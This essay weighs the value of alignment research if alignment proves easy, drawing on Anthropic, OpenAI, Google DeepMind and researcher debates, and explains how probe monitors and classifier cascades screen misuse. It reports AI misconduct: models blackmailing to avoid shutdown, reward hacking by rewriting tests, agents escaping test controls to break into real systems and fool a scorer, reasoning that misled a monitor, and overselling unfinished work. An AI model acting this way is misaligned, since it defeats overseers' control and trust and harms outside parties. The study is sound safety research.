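# What alignment research is worth if alignment turns out to be easy

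## The claim that alignment research pays off either way

AI alignment research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that try to do what their developers and users intend. Much of it grew out of the worry that companies may one day build systems far more competent than human experts, and that people might be unable to correct such a system if it pursued goals that conflict with human interests. Some researchers expect companies' current training methods to prevent this however capable the models become, while others expect those methods to fail at some point, perhaps without warning.

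Some people who do or fund alignment research call it a hedge against uncertainty about how hard alignment will be. They argue that the research helps prevent a catastrophe if alignment proves hard, and still makes AI safer and more useful if it proves easy. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made an early version of this argument in its essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The argument leaves open how much the research would be worth if alignment proved easy.

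### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A narrower definition is enough for judging whether alignment research is a good hedge, in which an aligned system tries to do what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set.

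Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. An aligned assistant looks for the cheapest flight but may overlook a baggage fee and pick the wrong one. This is a failure of reliability, which is how consistently a well-intentioned model does a task correctly. A misaligned assistant might pick whichever flight tends to earn it a good rating and call it the cheapest. Misuse is harm that a person does with the help of a model that follows the request, as when the traveller asks for a forged boarding pass and the assistant produces one. If alignment turns out to be easy, misalignment goes away, but reliability failures and misuse remain.

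Default training is the training a developer would give a model for commercial reasons, with no added effort to prevent catastrophic misalignment. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from very large amounts of text. Post-training then refines its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For example, if raters prefer clear steps for getting red wine out of a shirt to a rambling reply, the model becomes slightly more likely to give clear steps.

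Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in which a model uses the principles to generate feedback that people would otherwise have to give. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. For example, a model given a principle against presenting guesses as facts can compare two draft answers about a skin rash and rank the more candid one higher. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. The earlier one was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them, because the company thinks models that learn the reasons will handle new situations better. Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible responses,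 and Anthropic can train later models on the results.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn what the model represents and why it acts as it does. They want to examine these computations directly, even when they can ask the model about itself. Anthropic compared the work to reverse-engineering an unknown computer program, and hoped to one day audit models the way programmers review code. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. One of the simpler interpretability tools is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a single property from the activations, such as whether a message shows harmful intent.

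Oversight means the methods people use, often with AI help, to judge and correct a model's work, including work they could not check alone. "Scalable oversight" is the harder version, in which the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. Researchers have proposed debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge notices things it would otherwise miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the wider field as research on how less capable systems might oversee and control more capable ones.

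How much of this is already in use depends on what one counts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Anthropic, however, treated RLHF and Constitutional AI as early examples of the same idea, since both use a small amount of human supervision to produce a large amount of AI supervision. Anyone who claims a benefit for "oversight research" therefore has to say which kind they mean.

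Alignment evaluation tests whether a model has the aims and habits its developer wants, while capability evaluation tests what the model can do. A capability test might involve giving a model a faulty program to repair. An alignment evaluation might involve giving it a program that fails a check, along with permission to edit the check, to find out whether the model changes the program or the check.

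### Anthropic's three scenarios

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that nobody could confidently predict how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. The task might be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and the company divided that range into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenario, advanced AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through safety failures, because existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient for alignment. The remaining dangers are familiar ones on a larger scale: toxic output, deliberate misuse, the effects of widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment has no solution. People cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, or dictate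 its values, so they must not build one.

Anthropic expected its alignment research to serve a different purpose in each scenario. In an intermediate scenario, it expected to identify risks and find safe ways to train powerful systems. In a pessimistic one, it expected to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot work and to raise the alarm. The company conceded that in the optimistic scenario the stakes of anything it does are "much lower", since catastrophic failures are unlikely regardless. Even then, it said, alignment research would probably speed the arrival of beneficial applications and would reduce some of the near-term harms that AI systems cause, while better ways of measuring safety would demonstrate that the systems are safe. The company added that it might shift some of its effort towards helping policymakers with the remaining structural risks, such as those from changes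 in the balance of power.

Anthropic called this spread a "portfolio approach", but it aimed mainly at intermediate scenarios, where it thought research was most likely to have an outsized effect. It tried to do that work in a way that would also bring some benefit in optimistic scenarios. The essay lists possible benefits but doesn't measure any of them, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that its research is worth doing in every scenario. Neither point makes the claim false.

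The essay also suggests that if alignment is easy, some kinds of alignment research may be worth a good deal more than others. Anthropic used "alignment capabilities" for new methods of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, such as debate and Constitutional AI. It used "alignment science" for work that checks whether those methods succeeded, which includes interpretability and much of evaluation. The company wrote that its alignment capabilities work might be its most impactful research if safety turned out to be quite tractable, and that it would depend more on alignment science the harder the problem was. On that account, interpretability looks like a weaker hedge than new training methods.

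The essay does give interpretability one role that matters before anyone knows how hard alignment is. Anthropic expected good training to eventually produce models that pass even very hard tests. Passing could mean that alignment was easy all along, or that the models had learned to appear aligned on tests without being aligned. Anthropic thought interpretability had some chance of telling these two cases apart, and that other methods had almost none.

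Anthropic staff still reason this way. When Anthropic announced its new constitution in January 2026, it wrote that its current training methods might work now but fail as models become more capable, and gave this as one reason for continuing with evaluations, safeguards against misuse and interpretability. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, made a similar case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), using a scale of difficulty that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. He was quite positive about the models of the time, but thought it still very possible that aligning their successors would be as hard as the Apollo programme.

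### Why a funder would want a hedge

Funders such as government offices, charitable foundations and research directors inside AI companies have to commit people and money before anyone knows how hard alignment is. Waiting to find out is risky because, as Anthropic warned, the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

One response is to spread the money over many projects. The forum post *saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* argues that some approach may turn out to be exactly right for the difficulty of the problem, and that it would be foolish if nobody had tried it because half the field thought it doomed and the other half thought it excessive. Hedged research is meant to give the same protection within a single project, through work that should be useful whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard.

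Two possible futures are enough to begin analyzing this decision. In an easy world, default training aligns even very capable systems, while in a hard world it leaves capable systems dangerously misaligned. The hard world includes Anthropic's intermediate and pessimistic scenarios.

| | Research useful only if alignment is hard | Hedged research |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy world** | Close to nothing | Some benefit, of unknown size |
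| **Hard world** | Possibly very large | Possibly very large, though perhaps smaller than for specialised work |

The bottom right cell matters because hedging may take time away from harder problems. A team that spends a year on a general monitoring tool, so that banks can also use it to catch fraud, can't spend that year on the hardest form of deception by a model. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the team gains in the top row.

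Some strategies fail as hedges because they are strongly beneficial if alignment is easy but can be dangerous if it is hard, as Sammy Martin points out in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. Releasing ever more capable models quickly is a plausible example, since it brings the benefits of AI sooner but leaves less time to discover that the training has failed.

### Why the easy world needs its own test

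The claim that alignment research pays off either way can be true but misleading if the benefit in one of the two cases is close to nothing. An umbrella is also useful on a dry day, as a walking stick, but nobody would pay much for that. A shop that advertised umbrellas as worth buying in any weather would mislead its customers, even though the advertisement was true.

The value of alignment research if alignment is easy matters most to people who think that outcome is likely. A funder who puts its probability at two in three should expect a two-in-three chance of getting only the value in the top row of the table. A funder who is nearly certain that alignment is hard can reasonably reply that the top row makes no difference, because averting a catastrophe is worth so much more. That may be right, but then the claim that the research pays off either way adds nothing to the argument, and the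 research has to be justified only by its value if alignment is hard.

The claim can also protect weak projects from criticism. If someone doubts that a project would help against a deceptive system, its defenders may reply that it has practical benefits today. If someone doubts those benefits, they may reply that the project is insurance against catastrophe. Both replies can be sincere, but a project that is mediocre on both counts can survive for years this way. A separate estimate of what the project is worth if alignment turns out to be easy prevents its defenders from switching between the two.

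Anthropic's list of uses translates into four benefits that one could try to estimate:

- **Misuse prevention.** Tools for detecting a model's bad intentions might also detect a user's, for instance when someone asks for help with a cyberattack.
- **Reliability.** Methods for supervising difficult work might catch ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose in a medical summary.
- **Verification.** A hospital that buys an aligned system cannot see that it is aligned, and may need evidence before letting the system handle prescriptions.
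- **Public trust.** People may be readier to accept and use good systems if they have grounds for thinking them safe.

The estimate has to start with a definition of "easy", because a generous one can count much alignment research as part of default training and leave little for the rest to add. Each of the four benefits then needs its own evidence. The estimate should count only counterfactual value, which is the benefit of a piece of work minus the benefit that would have occurred without it. For example, if a chatbot invents refund policies, customers complain and the company has a reason to fix it whether or not any alignment researcher is interested.

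Any remaining benefits have to be weighed against other uses of the same resources. A researcher who spends five years on interpretability is not spending them on defending hospitals against hackers, and the value of the best such alternative is the opportunity cost. The alternatives may be strong if alignment is easy. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* argues that misuse becomes a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is, and that easy scenarios call for moving resources towards addressing misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics. Alignment research could therefore have real benefits in an easy world and still be a poor choice, if people would achieve more by working on those problems directly.

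## Deciding what counts as easy alignment

People who say that alignment may turn out to be easy can mean different things, and alignment research would be worth a different amount in each case. Suppose a town has clean tap water. The spring may have tested clean, it may be clean but untested, or it may be dirty and made drinkable by a treatment plant that runs day and night. A visitor can't tell which is true from a glass of water, but the difference matters a great deal to a council deciding whether to hire another water engineer.

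### Three versions of an easy world

In a known easy world, default training aligns very capable systems, and researchers have enough evidence to be confident that it does. Work on preventing a catastrophe from misaligned AI is then valuable only for its side benefits, such as catching misuse.

In an unproven easy world, default training works just as well, but nobody can tell. Developers may delay a harmless model, and cautious customers may refuse to use it. Research that settled whether the training had worked would end these delays and refusals, so methods of checking a model could be very valuable even though they would never find a problem.

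In a maintained easy world, systems stay aligned only while researchers keep doing roughly as much alignment work as they do today. Strictly, this is a hard world, because default training includes no such effort, but some optimists seem to have it in mind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, but he has also said that the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit at once. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, is more worried but also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a view closer to the strict definition. The same article reports that he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50%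 to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Under the maintained version, funders shouldn't credit each new project with the value of the whole field. The town would fall ill if its treatment plant closed, but that doesn't mean it needs a second one. Their estimate should therefore keep to the strict definition and treat the unproven version as the normal case, since nobody yet has the evidence needed to know that alignment is easy. It should count upkeep separately and value it at what one more researcher would add.

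### Why default training keeps changing

Even under the strict definition, what counts as easy depends on when the definition is applied. RLHF began as alignment research, and developers now use it because people prefer the resulting products. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that many alignment techniques make a system more useful and easier to sell, which is why researchers keep arguing over whether such work is alignment research. Once a technique helps sell products, it becomes part of default training, and "easy" then covers more cases.

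A case from Anthropic shows how blurred the line can be. In early 2025, some models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Jan Leike, then head of the company's alignment science team, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company fixed this with some example conversations, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the model that scores answers. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the behaviour fell to essentially zero. A purely commercial developer would probably have paid for this fix, because blackmail would put customers off. But someone had to look for the behaviour first, and it was mostly alignment researchers who did.

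Commercial pressure can also add training that makes alignment harder. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that companies will want models, such as an AI chief executive, that can pursue goals in the world over long periods. Training a model to run a business profitably rewards it for acquiring resources and influence. Default training in a few years may therefore use better safety methods but also teach more dangerous behavior.

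For a funder, the sensible baseline is whatever methods developers routinely use at the time of the decision. This gives past research no credit, which would be unfair in a history of the field but is right for deciding future spending. It also means that the good behaviour of today's leading models is poor evidence about default training alone, because their developers have done a good deal of deliberate alignment work on them.

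### Easy worlds on the ten-level scale

Sammy Martin's 2023 scale ranks possible worlds by which technique would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world's overall situation. It builds on an informal scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic.

| Level | What would be enough | Type of world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaling up models without giving them plainly harmful goals | Easy |
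| 2 | Diligent RLHF | Easy |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, with AI feedback on cases that human feedback misses | Easy |
| 4–5 | Scalable oversight, at level 5 with help from AI researchers | Hard, unless these methods become standard |
| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability | Hard, unless these methods become standard |
| 7–8 | Experiments on dangerous systems, or theory worked out in advance | Hard |
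| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Hard |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible | Hard |

The important boundary comes after level 3, the last level at which a developer can align a system by judging and correcting what it does. Martin assumes that beyond this level, a system that understands its situation and earns perfect ratings has probably learned to produce what its raters want to see, so its good behaviour is no longer good evidence that it is aligned.

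Known and unproven easy worlds occupy the same three levels, because the scale measures what works and doesn't measure whether anyone knows that it works. A maintained easy world can be at a higher level. Martin guessed that GPT-4 needed level 2 or 3, about where developers' methods already were, and that its successor might need level 5. If so, researchers have to keep the methods in use ahead of the level that the newest model requires. If they manage that every time, models will always look well behaved, and an observer could easily conclude that the problem was at level 2 all along.

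The order of the lowest levels is disputed. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that human feedback directly rewards a model for fooling its raters, so plain prompting would be safer than RLHF in somewhat harder worlds. If he is right, RLHF is a poor hedge against those worlds. Martin accepted the argument for worlds where deception arises by default, but thought RLHF was better in easy ones, where diligent feedback removes such tricks.

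### Garriga-Alonso's case that alignment is happening

Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (November 2025) sets out the evidence that alignment is easy. He was fairly, though not fully, convinced that intent alignment is "basically happening". If the classic account of the danger is right, heavier reinforcement learning should push models towards goals that people don't share. But he saw models getting smarter and following their developers' intentions more closely.

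Garriga-Alonso's first piece of evidence is an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model acting as a stock trader received an illegal tip about a merger, along with pressure from colleagues to make money, and it bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had guessed what its managers wanted. The rate fell to nearly 0% when Apollo's instructions strongly discouraged the behaviour and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. This suggests that the model was trying to do what it was asked, and it is hard to reconcile with a fixed aim to deceive. The result is less reassuring about misuse, because a hint from a manager was enough to make the model break the law.

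Garriga-Alonso also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained a probe to detect lies and then used its readings as a reward when training a model. Lies fell from 25% to 5% of cases. He was surprised that the model didn't learn to fool the probe, which the researchers never updated during the run. The result is encouraging, but it supports a maintained easy world better than a strict one, because the method depends on a lie detector that safety researchers had to build.

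He considers the evidence from jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what it was trained to refuse, roughly balanced. The research group FAR AI found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to trick. Larger models learned more efficiently from practice attacks, but attackers still gained ground faster than defenders in every model the group studied.

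Garriga-Alonso makes a bolder claim about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. He had expected far more of it, thought each release reduced it, and noted that models admit to it when asked. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute long pessimistic about alignment, reports that AI agents still often cheat, and that they sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning. That counts against the lesson he drew from the trading experiment, where the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the instructions were clear.

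The obvious objection to Garriga-Alonso's case is that models have behaved well only because they were too weak to do otherwise. He answers that they were also too weak to hide a plot. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, called a chain of thought, and he had never seen one scheming there to take over the world. His answer is good as long as the written reasoning accurately reflects why the model acts.

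### Hubinger's replies

Hubinger accepts much of this, and agreed with Garriga-Alonso that the current level of investment was working. But he objects that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People could still read a model's work and see what was wrong with it. The bad characters that training had accidentally produced were also easy to catch, because they wrote down their plans and revealed themselves in staged scenarios.

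In early 2024 Hubinger gave rough odds for three ways that training could end in catastrophe. He put 5–10% on pre-training producing a misaligned model by itself, which he lowered to 1–5% by late 2025. He put 10–15% on reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character, and 20–25% on heavy training on long real-world tasks, which he thought developers had barely begun. If he is right, the good record of models up to 2025 is weak evidence about the danger that worried him most.

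The two also disagree about whether people will get to learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso compares alignment to bridge building, where engineers study a collapse and build the next bridge better. He expects each aligned model to help align a slightly smarter successor, and doubts that any new model could gain a decisive advantage. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model wouldn't need such an advantage. If developers used it to design its successor, it could quietly align the successor to itself and leave any seizure of power for later. He added that Anthropic still relied extensively on human review to catch alignment problems, so the chain of models supervising models was some way off.

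Hubinger also argued that the gap between one model and the next keeps widening, which would make each handover harder. This part of the reply is weaker, because whether the gap is widening depends on how capability is measured. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, while scores that combine many benchmarks have risen roughly in a straight line. Sabotage would still be a worry without a widening gap, because it requires only one misaligned model that people trust with alignment research.

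Hubinger sounded more alarmed by September 2026, when he was leading alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

### Falling scores and rising stakes

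Leike's January 2026 essay gives the best measurements on the optimistic side. Anthropic used automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was a lot more aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Earlier in 2025, Leike had been nervous enough about the trend to write an internal memo, which he conceded "didn't age well".

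A model might score well because it recognises a test. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more alert to being tested. After it removed the data, the model was less alert to testing and also less misaligned, so Leike concluded that awareness of testing explained only a small part of the improvement.

Leike still called all this alignment "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. Once they can't, improving a model will feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 working on how to oversee hard tasks with no clear right answer, and had made little progress. Leike hoped that people would never have to align a superintelligence themselves, and would only need a model that was as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the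 work.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, doubts that AI can simply handle the remaining alignment work itself. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he agrees that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but he thinks the improvement is too slow for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Suppose one model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and each lapse costs $100, an average of 10 cents a task. Its successor misbehaves in only one task in 4,000, but people trust it with work where a lapse costs $1,000. The average cost rises to 25 cents a task.

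Barak did report some good news that bears on whether alignment is easy. In his view, developers had already passed the point where human supervision alone could keep models safe, yet alignment had kept improving. He thought this was partly because models had not schemed or colluded significantly, which let developers use them to monitor other models. He also warned that if models did begin to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

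### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. A training run that contributed to the model had reinforced cheating, which became more common during the run. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 AI agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer, and that they realised the attack was not allowed.

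Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company faulted the models for reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing the task recklessly. It found no hidden goals, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight.

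These incidents don't show that default training produces systems with secret long-term plans. The models were trying to pass tests that involved attacking something, and they ran without the safeguards that protect released products. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the models still went beyond the limits their developers set, which an aligned system does not do. The hundredfold drop is also better evidence about the surrounding protections than about the model's aims. If alignment is easy, the model should behave acceptably even when those protections fail.

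Claude Mythos 5 weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument from readable reasoning. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic's researchers edited the record to make this less believable, the model wrote more often that it might do real harm, but it carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence that its surroundings were real was unambiguous. Its stated belief therefore doesn't seem to have driven the attacks, and the same reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that nothing was wrong. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The falling scores Leike cites also came from audits, so they are better evidence about the situations auditors thought to try than about alignment in general.

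An optimist can fairly reply that developers are learning from their mistakes, as they should. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, and OpenAI has expanded its alignment training since July. Those improvements came from deliberate effort, which fits a maintained easy world better than a strict one. But customers don't want an agent that breaks into strangers' computers, so developers might have made the same effort for commercial reasons alone.

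Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a more pessimistic view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a more capable group of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and that every leading company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. Together, the incidents make it hard to believe, for now, that alignment is known to be easy. It may still be easy in a way no one has yet shown, if developers' ordinary methods become good enough to prevent these failures before the models become much more dangerous.

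### What remains when alignment is easy

If they do catch up, misuse and honest errors still remain, as they do even at level 1 of Martin's scale, where alignment needs almost no work. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose, and an aligned model may not be able to tell them apart.

In practice, it is hard to tell an honest error from misalignment. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt reported that the Claude models he used often stopped early and oversold unfinished work, and that he couldn't always tell whether they lacked the skill or were trying to look successful. He gave a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce the problem within a year for work like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks that even experts struggle to check.

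Easy alignment may suit owners with bad aims, because developers who can reliably give a model good values can use the same methods to give it bad ones. Leike notes that making an equally capable "evil version of Claude" would be pretty easy. In a prize-winning paper described in LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026), Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that alignment methods can also be used for censorship and manipulation. Their examples include Chinese companies that filter political content and Elon Musk's public efforts to steer the answers of the chatbot Grok.

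Even if researchers were certain that ordinary training produces aligned models, a hospital buying a model would still need proof that it was trained that way and that nobody had tampered with it since.

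## Estimating the benefit for preventing misuse

People can still misuse an aligned model, because it can't always tell whether a question comes from a nurse or a poisoner. The problem is especially hard in computer security, where attackers and defenders do much the same work. Banks pay testers to look for weaknesses in their networks, and thieves use the same tools to look for the same weaknesses. A model that refused every such request would be useless to the testers. Better alignment solves part of this problem, since an aligned model won't help someone who admits to planning a theft. A more capable model should also catch more lies, but it can't know facts that a user has hidden, or that several people asking innocent questions are working together.

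Developers therefore run monitors, which check messages for signs of harm and can block an answer. Monitors don't prevent misuse by a model's own developer, which is a problem for verification to address. The strongest case that alignment research helps prevent misuse is that some monitors use probes, which researchers first developed to study what a model represents internally.

### How a probe screens a message

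The obvious way to monitor a model is to have a second language model read every message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations that the monitored model already computes.

To build a probe, developers first collect messages that experts labelled as harmful or harmless. They run each message through the model and save the activations for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Kramár and colleagues saved activations from a layer halfway through the model and used only about 3,200 training examples.

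The developers then train the classifier. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in a token's activations. Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. To get a score for the whole message, the probe averages the scores of its tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, x₁ is the list of activations for the first token, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a message has two tokens, each with two activations, and the weights are 2 and −1. A token with activations 1 and 0 scores 2, a token with activations 3 and 1 scores 5, and the message scores their average, 3.5. Real tokens have thousands of activations each, but the arithmetic is the same.

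A standard formula turns the score into a number p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + b))

Training also sets the constant b. If b is −3, the message above gets a p of about 0.62. The developer chooses a threshold and flags any message whose p exceeds it. A low threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent people. Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

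Finally, the developer can pass uncertain cases to a larger model, an arrangement that engineers call a cascade. It needs two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

- If p ≤ t₁, the message goes through.
- If t₁ < p < t₂, a larger language model reads the message and decides.
- If p ≥ t₂, the system flags the message.

With t₁ at 0.2 and t₂ at 0.95, the message above goes to the larger model. Airports similarly send everyone through a metal detector and search by hand only the people who set it off.

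### A short request in a very long input

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. They chose this subject partly because it is difficult, since a student who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning a new attack.

The simplest probes failed badly on long inputs. The team placed harmful requests in large collections of computer code, making inputs of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of these attacks, because the code's many low scores outweighed the request's few high ones. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the 899,900 tokens of code around it score −1 each. The average falls from 5 for the request alone to −0.999 for the whole input, almost the same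 as for the code alone.

An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%. The team fixed this by no longer averaging over the whole input. The probe they selected slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result. It missed only 3%, even though the team had trained it only on short messages. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

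The repair causes more false alarms, because a long input contains hundreds of thousands of windows and any of them can trigger one. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe.

Across all the tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.0% when the team prompted it to do the same job, and a plain linear probe had 6.2%. The cost figures in the paper belong to different ways of running the system:

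| What checks the messages | Cost compared with a language model checking everything | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The probe alone | Over 10,000 times lower | Close to Flash |
| The probe, with Flash reading a few uncertain cases | About 50 times lower | Slightly better than Flash |
| The probe, with Flash reading 8% of cases | Perhaps 12 times lower | Better than the probe or Flash alone |

The figure of 12 is a rough calculation from the 8% share and assumes that the messages passed to Flash are of average length. The differences in accuracy are small and the margins of error are wide, so the safer conclusion is that a probe can do nearly as well as a language model for almost no extra computing, and can match one with occasional help from a language model.

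Both did much worse on attacks that another model had disguised, with Flash missing 21% and the probe 42%. Google has still used the findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. That shows the company thinks the probes are worth running, but a count of prevented attacks would be stronger evidence of their benefit.

### Fewer refusals for less computing power

Anthropic has also used probes against a rarer and more serious kind of misuse, requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its 2025 system, Constitutional Classifiers, used separate language models to screen users' requests and Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse 0.38% more harmless requests.

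Anthropic also found in 2025 that using a probe as the first stage of a cascade could cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. It had not yet tested the cascade against people trying to fool the probe.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) rebuilt the system in stages. The first stage used one classifier to check the question and answer together. An answer about "food flavorings" can look innocent on its own, even if the question shows that the user is using the phrase as a code name for dangerous chemicals. Checking both together made the system harder to fool but increased the computation it needed by half. The next stage put a smaller classifier in front, so that the large one processed only about a tenth of the traffic.

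Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, and the system combined the two scores to reach a decision:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team compared the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
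|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold cut in cost from the single large classifier, the most expensive of the four designs, to the design with a probe. Compared with the older design, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

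The size of the drop in refusals also depends on which older system is the baseline. When the team ran the new system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for its 2025 system. But the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop happened before anyone added a probe.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the new system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight of the dangerous questions they were given. One weakness is too few to estimate the rate of discovery precisely. If the new system were as weak as the cascade without a probe, they would have found one or two on average in the same number of attempts. The new system is therefore probably about as strong as that cascade, and much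 cheaper, but the testing doesn't establish whether it is stronger.

### Monitoring an agent during a long task

Many users now give models tasks that take hours, and judging the whole conversation once is too crude for such long tasks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam that produces a new score at every token and keeps a running summary of what came before. The team trained it on more than a million short, separately labeled pieces of conversation so that the score can rise at a harmful request and fall again if the model refuses.

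In one test, a user asked an agent to help shut down a billing system, as if this were routine office work, then told it to overwrite the payment records with random data so that nobody could recover them. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large language model, flagged neither.

Alfano and colleagues set the probe and the Kimi K3 monitor to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a calibration set. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces overall, and the monitor caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe, because they had trained it on similar conversations, while Kimi K3 is a general model they hadn't trained for the task. On single requests outside a long conversation, the text monitors did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

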